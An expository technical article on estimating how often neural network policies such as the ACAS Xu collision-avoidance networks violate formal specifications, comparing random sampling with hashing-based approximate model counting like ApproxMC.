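# Approximate model counting for measuring how often neural policies violate specifications

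## What does it mean to measure how often a neural policy breaks a specification?

A neural policy is a trained neural network that maps an observation, or the state of some system, to an action, a class or a score. This broad definition includes both an aircraft controller that turns sensor readings into steering advice and an image classifier. A formal specification states exactly what conditions the output must meet on a given set of inputs. Trained networks often break such specifications on some inputs, and the violation rate is the share of inputs on which they do. Approximate model counting is one way to estimate that rate. In logic, a "model" is an assignment of values that makes a formula true, not a machine-learning model. An approximate model counter estimates how many such assignments a formula has without listing them.

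Most formal verification tools for neural networks report only whether a network satisfies a specification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the rules of the field's annual contest. Each test instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns ten points for either proving that the specification holds or finding one input that breaks it, called a counterexample. The score does not depend on how many counterexamples exist.

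### The violation rate

A specification has two parts. The precondition P picks out the inputs under consideration, and the postcondition Q is the requirement on the output. A policy f violates the specification at an input x if x meets P and the output f(x) fails Q. If there are finitely many inputs, the violation rate is a ratio of two counts:

p = (number of inputs that meet P and whose output fails Q) / (number of inputs that meet P)

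*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the rate this way, except that its postcondition describes the bad outcome, so the definition has no negation. Readers comparing papers have to watch for this difference.

Marzari and colleagues use a running example with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The specification requires the output to be at least zero for every input. At the input (1, 0), the weighted sums are 5 and −1, ReLU turns them into 5 and 0, and the output is −5. This one violation is enough for a yes/no verifier to report that the network fails the specification. To measure how often it fails, Marzari and colleagues lay a grid with steps of 0.01 over the input square, which gives 101 × 101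 = 10,201 points, and find violations at 8,951 of them, a rate of 87.7%.

There are infinitely many real-valued inputs, so the rate has to be defined with probability instead of counts. It is the probability that f(x) fails Q given that x meets P, where x is drawn from a distribution D. If D is uniform over a finite grid, this equals the fraction of grid points meeting P whose outputs fail Q. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, similarly divide the count for n-bit inputs by 2ⁿ and treat the result as a probability under uniform inputs. Because their denominator includes every input, they put any precondition into the event they count. A rate therefore depends on the distribution as well as the network and the specification, and it is hard to decide which distribution suits a policy that acts over time.

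The size of the input space also limits how small a nonzero rate can be. On the 10,201-point grid, the smallest is about 0.01%. With 100 binary inputs there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ points, so a rate of one in a billion still means more than 10²¹ violating points.

### ACAS Xu and property φ2

The standard test case in this literature is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains that engineers had stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is uncomfortably large for certified avionics hardware, and that 45 small neural networks can replace the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units each, and its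 five outputs are scores for clear-of-conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The lowest score marks the best action. There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

Property φ2 concerns a distant, slow intruder. Its precondition covers encounters where the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres) away, the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less. Its postcondition is that clear-of-conflict, the option to fly on, must not have the highest score, which marks the worst option.

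Many of the networks fail this. Marzari and colleagues count 34 failures among the 45, and *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) likewise arrives at 34 networks to repair. The nine networks whose previous advisory was clear-of-conflict fall outside φ2 as Katz and colleagues defined it, so the true proportion is 34 of 36. (Katz and colleagues themselves had reported 35, using floating-point arithmetic that, they warned, did not guarantee soundness.)

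A yes/no verifier gives all 34 networks the same verdict, but their violation rates differ widely. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) lists exact rates for three of them under uniformly distributed inputs: 0.15% for N4,9, 1.43% for N4,3 and 2.20% for N5,8, where the indices stand for the previous advisory and the time value. The worst of these breaks φ2 nearly fifteen times as often as the best. The exact counter took between four and a half and twelve and a half hours per network, even though each network has only five inputs.

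### From satisfiability to counting

The formula "(a or b) and (not-a or c)" has three variables, each either true or false, and four of the eight possible assignments make it true. The satisfiability problem, SAT, asks whether a formula has at least one such satisfying assignment. Model counting, also called #SAT ("sharp SAT"), asks how many it has. If a formula's satisfying assignments match a network's violating inputs one for one, a SAT solver finds a counterexample and a model counter gives the numerator of the violation rate.

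Ordinary networks compute with real numbers, which are awkward to encode in a formula over true and false. Satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, extends SAT with statements from some mathematical theory, such as inequalities between real numbers. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes encoding the network and the property as formulas in a theory such as linear real arithmetic, then giving both to the solver. Weighted sums are already linear, but a ReLU unit is linear only within each of two cases, input above zero and input below it. The solver may have to treat these cases separately, and 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, avoids most of this case splitting by splitting a unit only when other repairs keep failing. On the 35 networks that they reported as breaking φ2, the deepest chain of nested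 splits averaged 44, and all 35 together took just under 23 hours.

Finding a violation is still hard in the worst case. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Deciding whether a violation exists is in NP because checking a candidate takes only one run of the network. Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. The class #P contains the corresponding counting problems, where the task is to count the candidates that would pass the check. A fast algorithm for any #P-complete problem would give fast algorithms for the entire class.

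Marzari and colleagues show that counting violations is #P-complete by reusing the NP-completeness proof, which turns a logical formula into a network. For each clause of three literals q₁, q₂ and q₃, with values 0 or 1, a few units compute 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), which is 1 if any literal is true and 0 if none is. The network's output is the sum of these values over all n clauses, so it equals n exactly when the formula is true. With inputs restricted to 0 and 1, each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting the violations also solves #SAT. Baluta and colleagues also prove #P-hardness for binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. These are worst-case results, and Boetius and colleagues point out that they don't determine which problems people can solve in practice.

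### Three kinds of answer

Since exact counts are so expensive, tools usually return something weaker, and the kind of weakness matters more than one might expect.

Bounds are certain when the true rate is guaranteed to lie between them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute such bounds in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, as do Boetius and colleagues. Broadly, these methods cut the input space into pieces, prove some entirely safe and others entirely violating, and keep cutting the rest. The gap between the bounds is the probability mass of the pieces still undecided. For N4,9, whose true rate is 0.15%, the method of Boetius and colleagues gave a range of 0.00% to 3.31% after ten seconds and 0.08% to 0.29% after an hour.

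Under an additive guarantee, the estimate lies within a fixed margin η of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the small chance of error allowed. Random sampling produces guarantees of this form. A worked example in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has 99.9% confidence and a margin of five percentage points.

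An (ε,δ) guarantee limits the estimate's error relative to the true count C. The estimate lies between C/(1 + ε) and (1 + ε)C with probability at least 1 − δ, and the factor 1 + ε stays the same however small C is. Dividing the estimate by the number of inputs gives a rate with the same guarantee. Baluta and colleagues use the (ε,δ) definition for neural networks.

The table compares the three at two true rates. The settings are only illustrative.

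| Kind of answer | True rate 10% | True rate one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Certain bounds, with 1% of the input mass undecided | A range one percentage point wide that contains 10% | 0% to about 1% |
| Additive guarantee, η = 5 percentage points | An estimate between 5% and 15% | An estimate between 0% and about 5% |
| (ε,δ) guarantee, ε = 0.8 | An estimate between 5.6% and 18% | An estimate between 0.56 and 1.8 in a billion |

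At a violation rate of 10%, the relative guarantee has no advantage. The additive answer is slightly tighter, and the certain bounds are much tighter and can't be wrong. At one in a billion, the additive answer and the certain bounds are both too loose to rule out a rate of zero or one in a thousand. If a policy makes a billion decisions a day on inputs that follow D, a rate of one in a billion means about one violation a day, while one in a thousand means about a million. More sampling or more cutting shrinks the margin, but it has to shrink by many orders of magnitude before it helps.

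Two ACAS Xu networks show this in practice. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023) finds through exact analysis that N3,2 violates φ2, while Marzari and colleagues used a verifier to prove that N3,3 satisfies it. Boetius and colleagues ran two estimators of the violation rate on both networks. After a minute, one gave guaranteed bounds of 0.00% to 1.15% for N3,2 and 0.00% to 0.84% for N3,3. The other, which relies on sampling, returned an upper bound that rounds to 0.00% for each. These outputs don't show which network violates φ2. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, warns about missing rare events in this context.

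An (ε,δ) guarantee would by definition distinguish the two networks, because when the true count is zero, the permitted range contains only zero. This also makes the guarantee hard to compute. Any method that provides it for every formula can also decide, with high probability, whether a violation exists, so in the worst case it has to do at least as much work as a yes/no verifier. Baluta and colleagues state formally that no randomized method can give such estimates in polynomial time for all their networks unless NP equals RP, which hardly anyone expects. RP is the class of problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve with errors on one side only.

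### What a rate is for

The obvious use of a violation rate is to compare networks, which requires estimates tighter than the differences between them. The approximate method of Marzari and colleagues gave intervals for φ2 that averaged 2.83 percentage points wide, at 99% confidence. Its interval for N4,9 runs from 0.10% to 2.61%, and for N5,8 from 1.96% to 4.65%. These overlap, even though the true rates differ almost fifteenfold. Nobody chooses between N4,9 and N5,8, since each handles its own class of encounters, so a ranking of the 34 networks is mostly a guide to which one to repair first. Comparing the same network before and after retraining seems a more natural use of the rate.

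Marzari and colleagues also suggest minimizing the rate during training, which they plan to do in future work.

A violation rate can also be compared with a threshold. Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, argue that specifications for trained networks should be probabilistic. Training is random, so a network is very unlikely to behave correctly on its entire input space, and if it fails only on very improbable inputs, it may be reasonable to call it robust. On that view, a network can be acceptable despite a counterexample, as long as its violation rate doesn't exceed a tolerable level. If that level is 1%, an additive estimate with a small enough error margin is sufficient.

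This reasoning is much weaker when an attacker chooses the inputs. If the attacker can search for the one bad input in a billion, its rarity offers little protection, and a proof that no violation exists is far more useful than a low violation rate.

The violation rate also reflects any flaws in the specification. Katz and colleagues report that the φ2 violations later turned out to be acceptable behaviour. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. So the 2.20% for N5,8 correctly measures how often that network violates φ2, but it doesn't estimate how often the aircraft would be in danger.

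## When is random sampling enough?

The least compute-intensive way to estimate a violation rate is to draw n inputs at random from those that meet the precondition, run the network on each one, and report the share whose outputs break the postcondition. This requires the ability to run the network, but no logical formula or access to the weights. Using a model counter makes sense only if it improves on this baseline enough to justify the extra computation.

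### Estimating a rate to within a fixed margin

Each draw is like a coin flip that comes up "violation" with probability p. Hoeffding's inequality is a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value. For the observed share p̂ it gives

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ η) ≤ 2 exp(−2nη²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives the sample size for an additive guarantee:

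n = ln(2/δ) / (2η²)

A margin of five percentage points at 99.9% confidence takes 1,521 draws. At 99% confidence, a margin of one point takes about 26,500 draws, and a tenth of a point takes 2.65 million. Halving the margin quadruples the number of draws, but raising confidence from 99% to 99.9999% less than triples it.

The formula contains neither the input dimension nor the size of the network, so a bigger network makes each draw slower but doesn't require more draws. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, note that a single image from MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of handwritten digits, can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours within a small perturbation. Estimating the violation rate among them to within one percentage point still takes 26,500 draws.

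Random sampling is enough to compare the ACAS Xu networks. A margin of error of a tenth of a percentage point is small enough to distinguish the violation rates of N4,9, N4,3 and N5,8. Evaluating one of these networks once takes 13,000 multiplications, so a million evaluations per second is a modest speed. At that speed, sampling takes under three seconds per network, while the exact counter took hours.

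Hoeffding's formula also overestimates the number of draws needed when the rate is low, because it allows for the worst case of p = 50%. At p = 1%, about 66,000 draws usually give a margin of 0.1 percentage points, instead of 2.65 million. The Clopper–Pearson interval is automatically narrower when violations are rare. It contains every rate under which the observed number of violations would not be too improbable, calculated from the exact binomial distribution instead of a general bound.

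Sampling needs independent draws, which aren't always easy to get. If each draw is a trial on a physical robot, even a rough estimate takes a lot of work. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, estimates that measuring one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real trials. The precondition can also make draws hard to get. Drawing uniformly from a box of sensor readings, as in φ2, is easy. But if the only way to meet a precondition is to draw from a larger space and discard the inputs that don't meet it, and one input in a million qualifies, each useful draw takes a million attempts on average.

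### What zero violations prove

A network with violation rate p produces no violations in n draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% rate and 100 draws, where a tester sees no violations about 37% of the time.

If n random draws contain no violations, the upper limit on p at confidence 1 − δ is the rate at which such a clean run would have probability δ. That gives p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n), which is close to ln(1/δ)/n when n is large. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the limit is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". At this confidence level, a thousand clean draws rule out rates above 0.3%, but ruling out rates above one in a billion takes three billion clean draws.

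The textbook interval based on the normal distribution fails here. Its width depends on p̂(1 − p̂), so when a sample contains no violations, the interval shrinks to the single point zero, which would mean the network never violates the specification. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses Clopper–Pearson limits for this reason to certify black-box reinforcement-learning policies supplied by a vendor. Each sample is a whole simulated episode with noisy sensors and actuators. By the formula above, showing a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 episodes without a failure.

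### Testing a rate against a threshold

Often we only need to know whether the violation rate p stays below some tolerable level θ. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) introduces a tool called PROVERO to check this. It should return Yes if p ≤ θ and No if p > θ + η, each with probability at least 1 − δ. If p falls between the two thresholds, either result is acceptable. PROVERO needs only black-box access to the network, which may be randomized as long as one run doesn't influence the next.

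The obvious approach is to estimate p to within η/2 and compare the result with θ + η/2. Baluta and colleagues allot 12 ln(1/δ)/η² samples to this, which is over 55 million when θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. They estimate that this would take more than 1,083 GPU hours on a 152-layer network, at 70.9 milliseconds per image.

PROVERO tries to avoid most of this by asking easier questions first. Its building block is a test that takes two values θ₁ < θ₂ and draws

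N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ)

samples. It then compares p̂ with a cut-off between the two values. With high confidence, a Yes rules out p > θ₂ and a No rules out p ≤ θ₁. The test is cheap when the values lie far apart.

PROVERO starts with the widest possible intervals, from 0 to θ on the left and from θ + η to 1 on the right. If the test on the left interval returns Yes, PROVERO stops with a Yes, because p is then at most θ. If the test on the right interval returns No, it stops with a No. Otherwise it halves both intervals, keeping the halves nearer the threshold, and tests again. Once the intervals are no wider than η, it runs a final test on θ and θ + η. Any of these tests could err, so each gets only a fraction of the error budget δ. In the example above, if the true rate is 0.3, PROVERO stops with a No after 4,246 draws.

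Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 33 MNIST networks with up to about 90,000 hidden units and on five ImageNet classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units. On the MNIST networks, it needed 27 times fewer samples than the obvious approach at θ = η = 0.01, and 687 times fewer at θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001. On the ImageNet networks, it needed about 74 times fewer. PROVERO returned an answer for more than 95% of the inputs within its time limits. ERAN, a verifier designed to prove that no violation exists, timed out on all five ImageNet networks.

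These ratios overstate PROVERO's advantage because the baseline uses more samples than it needs. By Hoeffding's inequality, 2 ln(1/δ)/η² samples are enough for the same decision. That is a sixth of the budget Baluta and colleagues allow, so the baseline should need about 9.2 million samples instead of 55 million.

The 687-fold reduction in draws comes from a sample size that takes θ into account, since an observed share fluctuates much less when the true rate is low. Again, little of the reduction is due to the adaptive search. The median image in that experiment took 83,121 draws, exactly the number the formulas give for running all ten right-hand tests and then the final one. Because θ is smaller than η in this setting, no left-hand test can stop early with a Yes, so a network that passes always needs the full number of draws. The final test alone, with the whole error budget, would have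 taken 18,996 draws, so the search more than quadrupled the draws for the median image.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

Li, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by experiment. Their tool, ProCerDCL, mainly checks whether compiling a network (translating it into faster code for particular hardware) changes its predictions, but they also ran it on the robustness problem that PROVERO addresses. ProCerDCL replaces the family of intervals with a single sequential test, which updates a confidence interval for p as draws come in. The test returns Yes when the upper limit falls to θ and No when the lower limit rises above θ + η. If it reaches a cap on the number of draws first, it stops without an answer.

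Ordinary confidence intervals lose their stated error rate when checked repeatedly. A 99% interval has a 1% chance of missing p at one fixed sample size, but someone who checks after every draw and stops when it is convenient has thousands of chances to be wrong. ProCerDCL can either divide δ among all the planned checks and use a Clopper–Pearson interval at each, or use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain p.

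On 50 inputs in each of four settings, PROVERO used 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws as ProCerDCL with a confidence sequence. For a small MNIST network, PROVERO averaged 375,000 draws per input and ProCerDCL averaged 90,700. ProCerDCL also has a stricter contract, which counts any Yes or No between θ and θ + η as an error, so it sometimes gives no answer. In the compiler checks at θ = 0.001, it returned 817 acceptances, 4 rejections and 19 inconclusive results.

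Sequential tests are also spreading in robotics, where samples are hardest to collect. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder et al., 2026) uses them to compare robot policies with fewer trials, scoring each trial on more than success or failure.

Low thresholds still require many samples. When violations were nearly absent, ProCerDCL took about 12,400 draws to certify θ = 10⁻³ and about 129,000 to certify 10⁻⁴. A fixed batch of 4,603 draws would also certify 10⁻³ at 99% confidence, but only if none were violations. With either method, a threshold ten times lower requires about ten times as many draws. In *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis that includes the PROVERO work, Baluta (2023) acknowledges that later methods improved on its sample counts but that rare events remain "a natural limitation".

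### Does the share of bad inputs predict attacks?

PROVERO's main application is robustness. Baluta and colleagues define an image's adversarial density as the share of its perturbed versions within a perturbation radius r that the network misclassifies. This is the violation rate of a robustness specification. They then search for the largest r at which PROVERO still certifies a density below 0.1%, and call that radius the image's adversarial hardness.

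How common adversarial examples are can matter for security, even though rarity is little protection against an attacker. For example, randomized smoothing is a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. It may give the wrong answer for a network whose adversarial examples are all far away but numerous, and the right answer for a network with one close but isolated adversarial example.

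Baluta and colleagues also found that hardness correlates with the success of attacks. They compared it with the smallest perturbations found by two gradient-based attacks, PGD and C&W, on 25 images per network. The correlation averaged 0.858 for PGD and 0.844 for C&W, but it was weaker for some networks, including the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 (0.58 and 0.49).

The result has held up only partly. Li, Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison using a different attack on 24 combinations of network and image dataset, and found an average correlation of about 0.55. For two ResNets on ImageNet, the correlation was close to zero, between −0.07 and 0.20. The certified radii were also often several times larger than the perturbations the attack needed. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is very unlikely to be the one an attacker would choose.

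The search for a radius runs a separate test at every radius it tries, and each test can give a wrong answer. With up to 32 tests at 99% confidence each, Li, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the final radius carries only 68% to 78% confidence. Dividing the allowed 1% error among the tests restores 99% confidence but requires about one and a half times as many draws. The search also assumes that the density of violations grows with the radius, which is not always true. For example, if the inputs lie on a line and the violations are the points between 1 and 2 units from the centre on either side, they make up half of the inputs at radius 2 but only 5% at radius 20.

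Density is therefore a reasonable way to rank small classifiers but a poor substitute for attacking a large one. Counting the violating inputs exactly would not fix this, because the problem is what density measures.

### Estimating a rate to within a fixed factor

Sampling struggles once the question is how rare a rare violation is. That calls for an (ε,δ) guarantee. For ε up to 1, Chernoff bounds, which are sharper than Hoeffding's inequality when p is small, limit the two ways of failing:

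Pr(p̂ ≥ (1 + ε)p) ≤ exp(−ε²np/3)

Pr(p̂ ≤ p/(1 + ε)) ≤ exp(−(ε/(1 + ε))²np/2)

Both bounds depend on n only through np, the expected number of violations in the sample. Take ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, a loose but common setting for approximate counters. With np = 18, the first bound is 0.021 and the second is 0.169, which add up to just under 0.2, so 18/p evaluations are enough.

The table gives the corresponding running times on one machine. The small network processes a million inputs per second. The large one takes 0.003 seconds per input, the average that Baluta and colleagues report for their ImageNet networks.

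| True rate p | Evaluations (18/p) | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,800 | 2 milliseconds | 5 seconds |
| One in a million | 1.8 × 10⁷ | 18 seconds | 15 hours |
| One in a billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ | 5 hours | 1.7 years |
| 2⁻⁶⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 660,000 years | 2 billion years |

Sampling also splits perfectly across machines, so a thousand GPUs cut the 1.7 years to 15 hours. Measuring a rate of one in a billion therefore takes a lot of compute for a large network but is still feasible, and for a small network it takes an afternoon. Small networks are also the easiest to turn into formulas, so at this rate sampling is practical for the same networks that suit counters best. The rate in the last row, 2⁻⁶⁰, corresponds to one violating assignment of 60 binary inputs, and no amount of hardware makes sampling practical there.

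The 18/p rule is circular because choosing n requires knowing p. Huber (2022), in *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables*, points out that a sample size fixed in advance gives no guarantee on the relative error. Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross solve this by fixing the number of violations instead and sampling until that many have appeared, so runs are longer when violations are rarer.

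*An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin* (Huber, 2013) refines this rule. For each draw, the method adds a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1 to a running total R. It stops at the k-th violation and returns (k − 1)/R as its estimate of p. The amount added to R between one violation and the next follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/p. Changing p therefore only rescales R, so the relative error has the same distribution whatever p is, and the necessary k can be calculated before the first draw.

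For ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, six violations are enough. Finding them takes 6/p draws on average, a third of the Chernoff figure. For smaller ε and δ, the method needs close to the fewest draws possible. To get within 10% with 95% confidence when p = 1%, it needs about 38,500 draws on average, while the original stopping rule needs 116,700. Even someone who knew p in advance would need 37,550.

A better statistical method might need slightly fewer draws, but the expected number would still grow in proportion to 1/p. Huber also proves a lower limit on this number for any method with such a guarantee, which is about 84/p for 10% accuracy at 95% confidence.

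The proof covers methods that learn about the network only by checking whether independent random inputs violate the specification. It does not apply to importance sampling and splitting, which direct the draws towards violations, or to model counters, which use the network's weights. In 2019, Mangal and colleagues proposed combining sampling with symbolic analysis of the network to reduce redundant draws.

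At very low rates, it also becomes less clear which network the rate describes. Li, Zhang and colleagues evaluated 25,088 perturbed digits in batches of 256 and then one at a time on the same compiled network. Four decisions changed because the compiled code does arithmetic differently for different batch sizes. Sampling at least measures the network as it runs in one particular configuration. A method that analyses idealized arithmetic could return a rate of one in a billion that is accurate for the idealized network, but the deployed network's rate could differ.

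If the true violation rate is zero, the stopping rule never ends the sampling. The tester can stop after n draws without a violation and report an upper bound of 3/n, but this bound is additive and doesn't distinguish a perfect network from one that fails once in 10n inputs. With 60 binary inputs, there are 2⁶⁰ input combinations, about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. Running the network on all of them gives the exact count and takes fewer evaluations than the 2 × 10¹⁹ random draws in the table.

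## How does an approximate counter estimate a count it cannot enumerate?

Random sampling almost always misses a rare violation, but a SAT solver can search for one. Meel's *The Rise of Approximate Model Counting* illustrates this with the 364,000 residents of Bochum, Germany. If only five of them like coffee, a survey of 50 people will most likely find none. A SAT solver can look for a resident who likes coffee, then for another who isn't the person already found, and so on. Counting all five takes six queries, because the last one confirms that nobody is left. But if half the residents like coffee, this method takes more than 180,000 queries, and a network with 100 binary inputs can easily violate its specification on 10²¹ input combinations.

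Hashing-based counters divide the solutions into many cells of roughly equal size, list the solutions in one cell, and multiply that cell's count by the number of cells. The best-known example is ApproxMC, which Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2013) introduced in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter*.

### Cutting the solutions into cells

ApproxMC divides the assignments into cells using random parity constraints, also called XOR constraints. A fixed rule such as "the first variable is true" might put all the solutions in the same cell, since nobody knows in advance where they lie. For each constraint, a coin flip for each variable decides whether to include it, and one more flip decides whether the number of true variables among those included must be odd or even. Any given assignment satisfies the constraint with probability one half, so each XOR keeps half the solutions on average. A set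 of m XORs picks out one of 2ᵐ cells.

The procedure has four steps:

1. List solutions of the original formula, up to a fixed threshold. If there are fewer than that, the count is exact and the work is done.
2. Otherwise, add random XORs until fewer solutions than the threshold remain.
3. Multiply the number of remaining solutions by 2ᵐ, where m is the number of XORs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh XORs and take the median of the estimates.

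To list a cell, the solver finds one solution, adds a clause that excludes it, and searches again.

As a small example, suppose a policy with four binary inputs a, b, c and d breaks its specification whenever at least two of them are 1. Of the 16 inputs, 11 do so: six with two 1s, four with three and one with four. With a threshold of five, three rounds might go like this:

| Round | First XOR | Solutions left | Second XOR | Solutions left | Estimate |
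|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and c differ | 6 | An even number of 1s among b, c and d | 3 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| 2 | b and d are equal | 5 | An odd number of 1s among a, b and c | 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| 3 | a is 1 | 7 | c and d differ | 4 | 4 × 4 = 16 |

The three inputs left at the end of round 1 are 0011, 0110 and 1101. The median of the estimates is 12, one more than the true count. Listing all 11 solutions would have been easier in this small example. With 10²¹ solutions and a threshold of 73, the procedure is the same but takes about 64 XORs per round.

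### Where the guarantee comes from

The estimate is accurate if the chosen cell holds close to the average number of solutions per cell. Let C be the total number of solutions and Z the number in the chosen cell after m XORs. The average of Z is μ = C/2ᵐ. How much Z varies around μ depends on whether solutions tend to land in the same cell.

*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that any two solutions land independently of each other. Two different solutions disagree on at least one variable, x. If the coin for x is flipped last, the outcome for the solution where x is false is already settled, because including x doesn't change its parity. Including x does flip the parity of the other solution, so that solution satisfies the XOR with probability one half, whether or not the first one does.

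This pairwise independence is enough to control the variance. When random quantities are pairwise independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Each solution is in the cell with probability 1/2ᵐ and contributes a variance slightly below 1/2ᵐ, so the variance of Z is at most μ. Chebyshev's inequality says that a random quantity lies at least a distance k from its average with probability at most its variance divided by k². Setting k = με/(1 + ε) gives

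Pr(|Z − μ| ≥ με/(1 + ε)) ≤ (1 + 1/ε)² / μ

If Z stays within this margin, it lies between μ/(1 + ε) and (1 + ε)μ. Multiplying by 2ᵐ then gives an estimate between C/(1 + ε) and (1 + ε)C, the range an (ε,δ) guarantee requires. The right-hand side depends on the average cell size, but not on C or the number of variables. At ε = 0.8, an average of 25 solutions per cell limits the risk to about 20%, whether the formula has a thousand solutions or 10²¹.

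Chernoff bounds would be tighter, but in their usual form they need full independence, which XORs don't provide. For example, if three of the assignments 00, 01, 10 and 11 satisfy an XOR, the fourth must satisfy it too.

There is one complication. The number of XORs isn't fixed in advance, because the counter stops at the first cell that looks small, and an unusually empty cell can make it stop too early. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2016), in *Algorithmic Improvements in Approximate Counting for Probabilistic Inference*, handle this with the threshold

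1 + 9.84 × (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) × (1 + 1/ε)²

which is about 73 at ε = 0.8 and 1,300 at ε = 0.1. Let m\* be the number of XORs at which cells average between 25 and 50 solutions (for ε = 0.8). The proof bounds the chance of a bad estimate separately for each place where the counter might stop:

- Stopping three or more XORs before m\* requires a cell that averages at least 199 solutions to hold fewer than 73. The probability is at most 1/62.5.
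- Stopping two XORs or one XOR before m\* can only give an estimate that is too low, since a cell with too many solutions would have exceeded the threshold. The probabilities of too low an estimate are at most 1/20.68 and 1/10.84.
- At m\*, Chebyshev's inequality gives at most 1/4.92. This also covers going past m\*, which only happens if the cell at m\* is far too full.

These add up to 0.36, so a single round is right at least 64% of the time. The median of nine rounds is wrong only if at least five of them are, which happens at most 18.9% of the time, just under the usual δ = 0.2. With seven rounds, the bound would be 21.7%, which is above δ.

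In practice, the estimates are much closer to the true count than the guarantee requires. Chakraborty and colleagues found a geometric mean error of 2.1% at ε = 0.8 on formulas that an exact counter could also solve. The guarantee is looser because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which allows for the worst distribution with a given variance. If a cell holds 50 solutions on average, the standard deviation of its count is at most about 7, or 14%, and the median of nine such counts varies even less. But a user who needs a guaranteed error of at most 2% still has to set ε = 0.02, which takes more computation.

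### What ε and δ cost

The threshold grows with 1/ε², and the number of rounds grows with log(1/δ). The table shows both, assuming that the number of SAT calls is proportional to the threshold times the number of rounds.

| ε | δ | Threshold | Rounds | SAT calls, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 73 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 73 | 67 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1,300 | 9 | 18 |
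| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,300 | 67 | 133 |

The number of calls also depends on how many cells the counter tries before it finds the right m. The 2013 version tried m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, drawing new XORs for every m. In the 2016 version, each round uses one fixed sequence of XORs, so every cell lies inside the previous one and the number of solutions cannot rise as m grows. The counter can therefore skip ahead by doubling m and then close in by halving the interval, so the number of calls grows with the logarithm of the number of variables. On one program-synthesis formula with 15,475 variables, the number of calls fell from 34,815 to 2,308 and the running time from almost six hours to half an hour.

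Rarer violations don't require more solver calls, which is the main advantage over sampling. With 100 binary inputs and a threshold of 73, the counter adds about 91 XORs when the violation rate is 10% and about 64 when it is one in a billion. If fewer than 73 inputs violate the specification, the counter adds no XORs and the count is exact. If none do, a single SAT call proves it.

### The hard part stays in the solver

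The number of SAT calls is a poor predictor of running time. Chakraborty and colleagues list one formula with 1,509 variables that took 1,480 calls and 1.5 seconds, or about a millisecond per call. Another formula, with only 211 variables, took 2,043 calls and more than five hours, or about nine seconds per call.

Theory predicts that some formulas must be hard to count. The standard input for SAT solvers is a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which joins clauses with "and", where each clause joins variables or their negations with "or". Baluta and colleagues translate any CNF formula into a binarized neural network and a property with exactly as many solutions as the formula. A fast counter for these networks, exact or approximate, would therefore also be a fast counter for every CNF formula. Both hardness results for binarized networks follow from this translation. Exact counting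 is #P-hard, and approximate counting with a relative guarantee in polynomial time would require NP = RP.

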